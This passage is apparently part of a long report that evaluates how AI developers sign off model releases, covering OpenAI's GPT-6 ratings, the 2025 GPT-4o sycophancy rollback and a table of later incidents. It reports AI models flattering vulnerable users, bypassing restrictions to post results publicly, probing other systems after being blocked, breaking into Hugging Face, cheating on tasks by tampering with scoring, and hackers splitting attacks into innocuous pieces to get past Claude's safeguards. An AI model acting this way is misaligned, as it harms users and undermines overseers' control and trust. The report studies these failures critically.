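The scores are good evidence that GPT-6 Sol is much weaker than Astra. The row with recent flaws is the most useful, because the answers are less likely to be in the models' training data. If GPT-6 Sol is also no better at hacking than a model people could already use, releasing it probably added little risk.

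There is less evidence that GPT-6 Sol falls below Critical. OpenAI relied on automated tests and doesn't report running anything on GPT-6 Sol like the long browser and operating-system tests it ran on Astra. It also doesn't state what score on any of these tests would indicate a Critical model. Astra is above the Critical threshold and GPT-6 Sol is well behind Astra, but the threshold could be anywhere between the two.

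A model's score also depends on how much computation it uses. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 79.1% on SEC-Bench Pro by generating more text as it worked, while GPT-6 Sol's best score was 66.3%. An attacker can pay for longer runs, so a model may be able to score higher than its best test result. OpenAI's conclusion is plausible, but a few expert-led attempts on real targets would have supported it much better.

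The card is even less informative about Astra's rating for AI self-improvement. OpenAI tested Astra on a set of real bugs from its research experiments that had taken experienced researchers hours to days to fix, and Astra solved 78% of them. OpenAI describes this as below its threshold for High but doesn't give the threshold in the text, so readers can't tell how close Astra came. In the appendix on the cheaper models, OpenAI describes the same result as below the *Critical* threshold, a much weaker statement.

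These ratings did not hold for the next generation of models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported in November that the new Astra had reached High for self-improvement and that the new Sol was Critical for cybersecurity. The September ratings may still have been right, since they covered different models, but a developer can't carry a "below threshold" rating over to a successor released two months later.

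### When tests can no longer rule out a danger

Anthropic had a similar problem with biology when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, long before Opus 4.6 became too capable for its hacking tests. It had not established that Opus 4 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a biological or chemical weapon, but it could not rule this out as it had for earlier models. It therefore applied its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards as a precaution. These included filters and better protection of the model's weights, the numbers that a thief would need to run a copy of the trained model.

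This changed what Anthropic had to prove. A developer can argue that its model lacks a dangerous ability, or that the model is safe even if it has one. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a forum post from later that year, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all moved to the second argument for biological weapons within about three months. They now had to stop extremists from misusing the models through the companies' products and from stealing the weights. Each company said only that its model might be dangerous.

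Astra scored above the High level on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, but OpenAI thinks two of those may have become too easy. It treats Astra as High "precautionarily" and says that laboratory studies with people might change that conclusion. In cybersecurity, OpenAI has replaced the tests it used for the High level with harder ones.

Precaution makes sense when a test is uninformative, because the developer can protect people without first settling a difficult scientific question, but the safeguards have to work. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested Astra with its safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and wrongly refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. An answer that gets through isn't necessarily dangerous, and OpenAI argues that an attacker would need repeated help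 over many steps. Still, anyone relying on these safeguards should want to know what was in the 17% of requests that Astra should have refused but didn't.

Applying safeguards as a precaution also makes it less urgent to find out what the model can do. If a company has already applied the High safeguards, a better test for High will not change its decision. It then matters more whether the model has reached the next level, where the tests are newer and the thresholds more uncertain.

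Developers also save effort by comparing a new model with one they have already assessed. In July 2026, Anthropic noted that Claude Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had assessed as posing very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 had no new worrying alignment properties. This is reasonable if the original assessment was right, but an error in it would carry over to every model compared with it. Soon afterward, when it released Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, because incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain.

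### Do the reports support their conclusions?

Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, reviewed reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and concluded that most failed to justify their safety claims. The models often did very well on tests of dangerous abilities, especially in biology and hacking, and the companies usually didn't explain why these results indicated safety.

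Another post from that period, *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, discusses OpenAI's conclusion that its model o3 was close to giving novices meaningful help with biological weapons but could not yet do so. On one of the four biology tests, o3 did so well that OpenAI called the test nearly saturated, and on the other three it matched or substantially beat human experts. OpenAI didn't explain how it got from these scores to its conclusion, or what result would have changed its mind. The post also criticizes Anthropic's claim that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not do software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, because Anthropic seemed not to have brought out the model's full ability on at least one test.

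These criticisms concern gaps in the published argument. They don't show that o3 was dangerous, and OpenAI may have had better reasons than it published. Stein-Perlman also wrote in a comment under the post that maybe these evaluations "don't really matter."

OpenAI's more recent cards answer part of the complaint. For each of Astra's biology tests, OpenAI gives the threshold, its source and the model's score. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) went further by separating the evaluations used to assess each threshold from those included only for information. That makes it harder to hide a worrying result among dozens of reassuring ones. Stein-Perlman's objection still applies to GPT-6 Sol's cybersecurity rating and Astra's self-improvement rating, for which OpenAI gives scores and a conclusion but not the threshold score that would connect them.

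*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, published by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, recommends that companies report results both with and without safeguards. Tests without safeguards show how dangerous the model would be if someone stole it or found a jailbreak, but tests with safeguards are also needed to show whether the safeguards work. OpenAI reports both for some of Astra's abilities. The two results for proof-of-concept exploits, 2.4% and 92%, are so far apart that either one alone would be misleading.

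## The GPT-4o update that passed its formal checks in April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Three days later, the company began withdrawing the update because it had made the model sycophantic, meaning that its answers put pleasing users ahead of honesty or their wellbeing. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) mentions a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT reportedly answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

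About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A few days later the company published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which describes the checks before launch and the argument for going ahead. Companies rarely explain a failed sign-off in this much detail.

### How changes that looked good added up to a bad model

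OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. For each one, staff tested many small training changes separately, combined them into a single model and evaluated the result.

Part of this training is reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety, popularity with users, and adherence to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The trained model's behavior depends on how much weight each signal gets.

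The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to reward agreement. The update also included fresher data and changes to memory. In an early assessment, OpenAI judged that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

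An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while user feedback gives them 5 and 9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and user feedback has 20%, the honest answer scores higher, 7.4 to 6.6. Cutting the main signal's weight to 70% looks harmless because the honest answer still scores higher, 7.1 to 6.9. But a second cut of the same size, to 60%, puts the flattering answer ahead, 7.2 to 6.8, and training starts to push the model toward flattery.

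Testing the changes one at a time could not have revealed the problem. But OpenAI also evaluated the combined model, so the final checks could have caught it.

### What the checks reported

| Check | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Responses to fixed sets of prompts on math, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good, including on behavior |
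| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | OpenAI reported nothing that blocked the launch |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model felt in conversation | Some testers thought it felt slightly off |
| Small A/B tests, which compare a new version with the old one among real users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between responses, and patterns of use | Users seemed to like the new model |

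The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they were designed largely to stop malicious users from getting dangerous help. They mostly did not cover the harm a sycophantic model can do to a user who has no bad intentions. OpenAI had some tests for other misbehavior, such as deception, but used them more to track progress than to decide on launches.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a New York Times investigation. They reported that OpenAI's engineers made many candidates for the update and narrowed them down to the few that scored best for intelligence and safety. One of these, known internally as HH, did best in the A/B tests, where users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

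The A/B result was misleading as evidence about sycophancy, because a more sycophantic model will get better ratings if people enjoy flattery. OpenAI had also trained the model on the same kind of user feedback, so the result couldn't independently confirm that the training had worked.

### The decision to launch

OpenAI had to decide whether to withhold the update because of some testers' subjective impressions, despite good results in automated evaluations and A/B tests. It released the update and later described that decision as "the wrong call." The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was giving those results more weight than the testers' impressions.

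It is unclear how specific the testers' warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, and that some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and validate users. Three employees told them the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

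Both accounts could be true if that discussion took place outside the formal testing. But the difference matters because discounting a vague feeling is much easier to excuse than discounting a named problem that the company's own Model Spec tells models to avoid. Georgetown Law asked who had authorized the release, which OpenAI's account leaves out. In June 2026, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general demanded the company's records on sycophancy (Tech Times, *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe*, 2026), so more details may come out.

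OpenAI did badly on all three of the opening questions, but worse on some than on others. It had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its launch checks included no test for it. The Preparedness Framework would not have helped, since it covers only catastrophic harm. The experts at least partly detected the problem, which the formal tests missed. Their warning reached the people deciding whether to launch, who went ahead anyway.

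### Four days in April

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and ended on Friday. OpenAI spent the next two days watching early usage and feedback. Users had started complaining right away. One mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe" and got a reply that the idea had potential. By Sunday, OpenAI saw that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives along with a user's messages, to reduce the damage quickly. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

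This fast response shows the value of being able to undo a launch, but monitoring works best when a problem is sudden and obvious. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known as GG, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was sycophantic too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. The company stayed with GG to preserve that version's gains in math, science and coding.

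The rollback removed the most embarrassing version, but the problem remained. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe harmful conversations that continued through the spring and summer, and families have sued OpenAI over some long conversations with ChatGPT.

### Was one test missing?

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI's list of checks lacked a test for sycophancy, and that adding one would fill the gap. Anthropic had already developed such a test in 2022, and Georgetown Law points to two public sets of test questions. OpenAI also had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but had not yet made their work part of the launch process.

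OpenAI added sycophancy tests after the rollback, and they seem to have helped. The *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) gives sycophancy scores on a fixed set of prompts, where lower is better. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 chat model 0.052, and the GPT-5 version that reasons before answering 0.040. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when training GPT-5, so its good results on a test of the same trait are not surprising. Early A/B tests are more persuasive because they used real conversations. In those tests, sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

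It is less certain that a test would have stopped the April update. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, agreed in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* that the company should have had one, but asked what it would have shown. The result would also have depended on the passing score. If OpenAI had required HH only to be about as sycophantic as its predecessor, GG, it would have been comparing HH with a model that was already too sycophantic. A series of updates could each pass a test like that while sycophancy gradually increased.

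### Or can no list be complete?

A more pessimistic explanation is that a company can never list every way a model might misbehave, so adding a test after each failure only guards against the same failure happening again. On this view, OpenAI should have given weight to the testers' unease, because people can notice a problem before anyone has written a test for it.

The GPT-5 launch gives this some support. OpenAI launched the model with a sycophancy test but without mature tests for emotional dependency or distress, as the system card acknowledged. By October, OpenAI had built new tests and used them on the August version of ChatGPT's default model. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that this version scored 0.507 for avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance and 0.273 for responding acceptably to signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, where 1 is a perfect score. An updated model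 scored 0.976 and 0.926.

These low scores exaggerate how badly the August model behaved in ordinary use, because OpenAI built the tests around cases that its models were handling poorly. Even so, the company had added one missing check to its list and then launched the model without a check for a closely related risk.

Probably no list of possible failures can be complete, and OpenAI concedes that its evaluations "won't catch everything," but these two examples are weak evidence for that. OpenAI's staff knew about sycophancy before April and about emotional dependency before August. The launch tests lagged behind what staff already knew, which is easier to fix than a failure nobody could have listed.

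Even if a tester's unease isn't a good enough reason to cancel a launch, it is a good reason to run a new test before deciding whether to launch. OpenAI staff could have asked HH and GG to assess the same few dozen terrible business ideas, or had testers pretend to have stopped their medication, and compared the answers. This might have taken a day or two.

### How often such a warning is wrong

The testers were right about this update, but OpenAI does not say how often they had been uneasy about updates that turned out fine. If it had overruled them on a harmless update, it would have had no reason to publish a long explanation. This case therefore can't show that a company should always listen to uneasy testers.

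The newsletter Interconnects points out that models that feel odd are common in AI development and that it can be very hard to tell what is wrong with them. Its writer sympathized with OpenAI's dilemma: "Relying on qualitative judgments feels risky!"

Suppose a company prepares 50 updates, 5 of them harmful, and its testers are uneasy about 4 of the harmful ones. If they are also uneasy about 9 of the 45 harmless updates, 4 of their 13 warnings are right, or 31%. If they are instead uneasy about 27 of the harmless updates, 4 of 31 are right, or 13%. The April episode fits both cases equally well, because it is a single correct warning and doesn't show how many false ones there were.

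Even the less reliable testers might be worth listening to. In the second example, the company would delay 31 updates to stop 4 harmful ones, which is worthwhile if a harmful launch does more than about eight times as much harm as a delay. Delaying a change to ChatGPT's personality by a week does little harm compared with exposing hundreds of millions of people to a model that might encourage them to stop taking their medication. Scrapping an update altogether is a greater loss than delaying it, and would require better evidence.

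### What OpenAI changed afterward

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat problems with a model's behavior as reasons to block a launch. It committed to block launches based on imperfect measurements or testers' impressions, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good." It also said it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It promised to let volunteers try some models early, but only "in some cases," so an outsider could hardly tell if OpenAI broke that promise.

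There is good evidence that OpenAI kept the first promise, at least initially. It tested for sycophancy before launching GPT-5, and again for a small update that made the model's personality warmer. Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* quotes the company as saying that the update caused no rise in sycophancy, though OpenAI didn't explain how the model's new compliments, such as "Good question," differed from flattery. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for a ChatGPT update a year later, has no section on sycophancy, though OpenAI may have run the test without publishing the result.

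The same system card gives an example of how OpenAI now handles conflicting evidence. In simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of the updated GPT-5.6 Sol's responses were acceptable, a statistically significant drop from 96.7% for the model it replaced. But experiments with real users showed no increase in bad responses about self-harm, so OpenAI released the update and said it would investigate the discrepancy and keep monitoring.

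That looks a little like April 2025, because favorable results from real users again outweighed a warning. The evidence was better this time because OpenAI had looked for harmful responses as well as signs that users were happy. The new model also did better on the test than versions of ChatGPT from earlier in 2026. Still, an imperfect measurement got worse while the online results looked good, and OpenAI had promised to block a launch in a situation close to this one. Whether the promise applied depends on how large a decline counts as a problem, and OpenAI has not given a figure.

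OpenAI partly kept its promise about communication. *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the update and linked to the system card, but it described only improvements. Users would have to open the system card to learn about the self-harm result.

OpenAI also kept offering GPT-4o long after it could measure the model's sycophancy. It replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, but many users missed the old model's personality, and *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that the company quickly restored it for paying customers. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, the model was still the company's highest-scoring for sycophancy, as Silberling reported in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (2026).

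## Incidents since 2025 compared with what had been checked

OpenAI's launch tests did not check for sycophancy, although its staff knew about the problem. Comparing other incidents with the framework and system card that applied at the time helps show whether they followed the same pattern. For each incident, the questions are whether the developer had listed the risk as severe, tested for it, got a warning from the tests, and acted before harm followed.

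| Case | Listed as a severe risk? | Tested? | Flagged? | Acted on in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | No formal threshold | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Espionage with Claude Code (September 2025) | No formal threshold | Yes | Not as a reason to hold back | No |
| Grok's antisemitic posts (July 2025) | No | No published test | No | No |
| Grok's sexualized images (winter 2025–26) | No | No published test | By reporters | No |
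| Self-harm after long ChatGPT conversations (lawsuits from August 2025) | No | Yes, but apparently not in long conversations | Only as a topic for study | No |
| OpenAI's long-running model in staff use (disclosed July 2026) | Partly | Yes, on shorter tasks | No | Partly |
| Break-in at Hugging Face (July 2026) | Yes | It happened during a test | Unclear | No |

Only the first of the table's seven rows ends in a plain yes. One in seven isn't a reliable estimate of how often sign-offs catch risks, because their successes are harder to see than their failures. OpenAI's delay of GPT-6 Astra, for instance, would add a second yes. Hindsight also makes it easier to say which test a developer should have run. Still, it is striking that Anthropic had no formal threshold for the one danger in the table that a developer caught in time.

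### Claude Mythos Preview: foreseen and acted on

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of hacking tests, though it learned little from the usual benchmarks. Anthropic ran 35 of the Cybench challenges, and the model solved every one in all ten attempts.

Tests on real software were more informative. Anthropic had previously worked with Mozilla to find flaws in Firefox, and Claude Opus 4.6 had turned those flaws into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so very reliably, though in a test setup without some of the browser's outer defenses. Outside testers also had an early snapshot of Mythos Preview attempt a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than 10 hours, and it was the first model to finish. The simulated network had weak security and nobody defending it, so the result is better evidence about the risk to poorly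 protected small businesses than to banks.

Anthropic's warning had outside support from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which reached a similar view. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement on multi-step attacks.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the restriction, and readers discussing *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier what do I think* disagreed about what this meant. One view was that the policy had failed to control the release. Another was that hacking was a specific danger outside the policy's scope, which Anthropic sensibly handled by other means. Both views can be right, because the decision may have been good even though the written rules did not produce it.

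The policy also requires Anthropic to publish a discussion of how a significantly more capable model changes its risk analysis. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that the company failed to do so when the requirement applied. If that is correct, Anthropic broke this rule during the same launch in which it made its most cautious decision, and a reviewer who scored only compliance would have marked down the best example in the table.

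*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, combined about 15 benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Skeptics had questioned the concern about Mythos Preview because GPT-5.5 matched it on several benchmarks and GPT-5.5's launch had led to no catastrophe. The two models had looked equal partly because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, and partly because both scored near the maximum on the older benchmarks.

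The index mostly measures how well a model exploits known flaws, and the evidence on how well it finds new ones is weaker. Across 21 large organizations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, just after Anthropic gave selected partners access. But the partners also received up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited piece of software that other AI tools had already checked.

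Epoch AI concluded that the danger was more than hype, and that a wide release would probably have forced everyone to patch software much faster. This conclusion supports Anthropic's judgment about the model's ability, but it can't show how much harm the restriction prevented, because nobody can observe the attacks that a wide release would have caused.

The restriction gave defenders time, whether the extra flaws were found because of the model or the money. It also shaped how Anthropic released its next model, which came out in June 2026 in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was released to everyone, with safeguards that block hacking and dangerous biology, and Claude Mythos 5 was released to a small number of trusted partners.

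### Claude Code: a known risk that led to harm

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group of hackers using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the Chinese state sponsored the group. The hackers targeted roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded against a handful. Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from exploring a network to attacking it.

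Hacking was a known risk. Anthropic had identified criminals using Claude for break-ins that June. Its system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May, reported tests of hacking skill and of how the model responded to malicious coding requests. Anthropic doesn't name the version of Claude that the spies used, so any comparison with a particular system card is approximate.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had no formal threshold for hacking in September 2025, so a model could be very useful to hackers without triggering any requirement. The policy listed cyber operations as an area needing more investigation.

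Anthropic's safeguards against this kind of misuse failed for a while. The hackers pretended to work for legitimate security firms and gave Claude the attack in pieces that each looked like routine technical work. Anthropic eventually noticed them because of the scale of their activity. Over the next ten days, it banned accounts as it found them, told the affected organizations and worked with the authorities. It then improved its detection tools.

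The original launch can reasonably be defended. The group relied mostly on freely available hacking tools, and a state-sponsored team could have attacked the same targets without Claude, though more slowly. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, including passwords that didn't work. Anthropic argues that defenders need the same abilities, and its investigators used Claude heavily to analyze the attack. On this view, the company accepted a known risk for a larger benefit, and some misuse was always likely.

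Anthropic never published how much misuse it expected, so the handful of successful intrusions in September 2025 may have been well within what it had accepted or far beyond it. If the company had written down before launch that it expected, for example, fewer than two serious intrusions a year, the incident would have shown that its estimate was wrong. Without such a figure, people can cite the same incident as proof that the safeguards failed or that monitoring worked.

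### Grok and ChatGPT: harms outside the severe-risk lists

In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler and posted other antisemitic material on the social network X. xAI apologized and blamed a change to the code and instructions around the model rather than the model itself. The change had been active for about 16 hours.

If that explanation is right, even a thorough pre-release review of the model might have missed the problem. A launch sign-off covers a model and its safeguards as they are on a particular day, but the company can change the instructions at any time. That July, xAI had only a draft framework, which dealt with catastrophic misuse and loss of control. A short test of the new instructions on a few hundred political questions would have been more useful than anything in that draft.

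The second Grok incident began in late December 2025, when users asked the chatbot to sexualize photographs of real people, including children. Grok complied on a large scale and posted the results publicly. xAI had finished its framework by then, but it still did not cover this kind of abuse.

Reporters found in August 2025 that an xAI tool would make nude videos of celebrities, so the risk could be foreseen without a new scientific method. The company tightened its restrictions in January 2026, after sexualized images had spread and regulators had started asking questions. In a working sign-off process, the August reports would have counted as a failed test.

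The lawsuits against OpenAI are harder to judge. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company over his long conversations with ChatGPT, and other families later sued too. OpenAI has denied in court that ChatGPT caused the boy's death. The lawsuits allege serious harm, but they don't establish how often ChatGPT contributes to it.

OpenAI checked answers about suicide before launches, but the tests did not resemble the way the most vulnerable people used the product. That August, the company acknowledged that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can weaken in long ones, which is where the families say the harm occurred. In its 2024 system card for GPT-4o, OpenAI had also mentioned that users might come to rely on the model emotionally, but it left the question for further study.

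Blaming the severe-risk frameworks for these incidents would be unfair, because a company that wants to prevent an engineered pandemic has good reason to keep that work separate from chatbot moderation. No such catastrophe has happened so far, but this is weak evidence that the frameworks work, since catastrophes should be rare with or without them.

But a launch sign-off covers more than the framework does, and these harms came from ordinary use by very large numbers of people. In all three cases, the company had written more detailed rules for disasters that had not happened than for harms that reporters, users or its own staff had already noticed.

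### Failures before release

The long-running model whose failures led OpenAI to pause access had disproved a famous conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In one test, OpenAI asked it to improve on a public benchmark for training a small language model quickly, and told it to post the results only to the company's Slack. The benchmark's instructions were to submit results on the public site GitHub. The model followed those instructions instead and bypassed the restrictions meant to keep it from posting there.

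The results were harmless, but OpenAI couldn't undo them. Although it closed the submission quickly, other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

Earlier models had stopped trying when they met the same restrictions, which helps explain why the existing tests had found nothing wrong. Tests don't reveal that a restriction is weak if every model stops at it, so an unchanged test that worked for one generation of models can fail for the next.

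The model's persistence also made its behavior harder to judge one step at a time. In another task, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions and kept trying after a security control blocked it. OpenAI's controls had mainly checked individual actions, many of which seemed acceptable unless viewed together. The espionage campaign had exposed the same weakness in Anthropic's safeguards, though in that case a person had divided up the work.

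During the pause, OpenAI trained the model to remember its instructions for longer and built a monitor that reviews a whole session and can stop it. When staff recreated a few of the situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. In one missed case, the model tried without good reason to get into computers assigned to other employees. The size of the improvement is uncertain because OpenAI gives no catch rate and the model did not always repeat its original behavior. The company then restored limited access and reported no serious problems in the following weeks.

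The day after publishing this account, OpenAI disclosed that the same model and GPT-5.6 Sol had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test with reduced safeguards (Kahn and Forlini, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*, 2026).

In February 2026, Anthropic held an early version of Mythos Preview back from general staff use for a 24-hour review, the first time it had done this with a model. A team ran about a dozen sets of checks, found no evidence that the model was pursuing harmful goals of its own, and recommended releasing it to staff. Anthropic later observed a few dozen significant incidents in internal use of early versions. In one, the model was asked by a researcher to stop a single evaluation and shut down similar evaluations for everyone, despite warnings to be careful. In another, it published a colleague's technical material on the open internet.

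The review missed the most worrying behavior. Anthropic says this happened because its automated tests had trouble imitating very long work sessions, only a few people had access to the model during the review, and the one-day limit encouraged them to look for blatant problems.

Reviews also missed problems because they were rare. If a model does something seriously wrong once in every 100,000 interactions, a review of 10,000 will probably miss it, but staff who use the model a million times should expect about ten cases. A larger review would help, but a one-day review cannot match the variety of a company's daily work.

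Both companies found these problems because they let a limited group use the model, watched what it did and kept the power to stop it. That is a good argument for releasing models in stages, but doing so also exposes employees, and sometimes outsiders, to failures the first review missed. Anthropic called this kind of surprise a concerning precedent but plans to repeat the 24-hour review, with trial runs beforehand and more tests inside the tools its staff use.

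### Attacks with open models

Even perfect sign-offs at the largest companies would not prevent every attack. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to the news site CyberScoop. Some attackers used cheap open models, which anyone can download and run and which no strict sign-off had covered. Others bought illicitly resold access to commercial models.

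This weakens the case for restricting a commercial model if an open one can do the same job. It matters much less when the commercial model is well ahead. Restricting Mythos Preview could give defenders a head start until open models caught up, though it could not keep the model's abilities from attackers forever.

Open models also make it harder to judge developers by attack statistics, because attacks that use them can raise the total even if every company with a serious framework improves.

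### What incident collections can count

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of AI agents misbehaving, taken from posts on sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. An AI classifier sorted the reports and rated 79% of the incidents as negligible or minor and 121 (3.4%) as severe. The most common type, at 43%, was overeagerness, where an agent does more than the user wanted.

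These complaints are unverified and come mostly from programming communities. They help identify kinds of failure that launch tests should cover, but they are much less useful for comparing models, because the number of complaints depends on how many people use each model. If one agent has 200 complaints from 10 million sessions and another has 50 from 1 million, the first has four times as many complaints but less than half as many per session. Developers rarely publish the number of sessions.

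Users also can't report incidents they can't see. The public learned of the Claude Code espionage only because Anthropic chose to disclose it, about two months after detecting it. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. OpenAI seems to have known about this for many months before the public found out.

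Companies that look harder for misuse will find more of it, so a developer that investigates nothing would have a cleaner record. A public index of malware research links 37 of Anthropic's labels for malicious groups to the company's *Countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), compared with one for the espionage report ten months earlier. Misuse may have grown a great deal in that time, but the two reports differ in scope, and Anthropic may also have got better at detecting misuse.

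### Do better frameworks go with better behavior?

Standardized tests avoid some of these problems because every model faces the same tasks. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a measure of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary work, for example by tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary to reach their goal. In one scenario an agent has to free up storage space and can do so by deleting a large file that another team is still using.

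The rates below are averages over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the rates for Anthropic, xAI and the worse of the two Google models. The framework scores come from Stelling and colleagues (2025).

| Developer | Framework score | Cheating rate of its best model | Cheating rate of another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2) | 14.1% (Claude Opus 5) |
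| OpenAI | 33% | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 1.1% (GPT-6.2 Sol) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon) | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| xAI | 16% | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) | – |

The two companies with the highest framework scores have the models that cheat least, and xAI comes last on both measures. The two rankings differ only in the order of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose framework scores are almost equal. At first sight, these results seem encouraging for frameworks.

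But four companies are far too few to rule out chance. The two rankings here differ only by a swap between neighbors. Four items can be ordered in 24 ways, of which one matches a given ranking exactly and three differ from it by one such swap. Two unrelated rankings would therefore agree at least this closely 4 times in 24, or 1 time in 6.

The order also depends on which models one compares. If Gemini 3.8 Flash replaces Gemini 4 Neon, Google drops below xAI. The two Google models are 54.8 percentage points apart, more than the gap between OpenAI's best model and Grok 4.7. The same company framework covers both Google models, so something else must explain most of the difference, such as their size, their training or how recently Google built them.

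The frameworks don't mainly address cheating on office tasks, so a company could have excellent rules on biological weapons and still release an agent that deletes other people's files. Safety may also depend on money and staff, in which case a rich and careful company would have both a better framework and better-behaved models, without one causing the other. The framework scores are from 2025, while most of these models came out in late 2026.

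The tracker has limits of its own. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small gaps between models mean little. The order also changes between tests. Google's newest models are among the strongest on the tracker's test of whether instructions hidden in the material an agent reads can hijack it. Faisal also notes that Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. Zico Kolter, one of its founders, chairs the OpenAI board committee that oversees safety decisions. Because an OpenAI model came first, his role is a reason to want a second measurement, though it is not evidence of bias.

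AISI tested frontier models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, some models recognized that the rules forbade an action and took it anyway. AISI had not prompted any of the models to cheat, and it treats its rates as minimums because its automated monitor may have missed some cases. Cheating is evidently common enough to persist after the launch checks of every developer in the study, whatever its framework.

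No systematic study appears to link what developers checked before launch to the incidents that followed. Stelling and colleagues measured written commitments, and Gray Swan measures behavior in tests. A proper study would compare individual launches because there are far more of them than companies. Before they knew the outcome, researchers would record what each sign-off had covered. They would then count incidents relative to how much people used the model. They would also need details, currently missing, of launches that companies delayed or stopped.

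## Forecasting misbehavior by replaying real conversations

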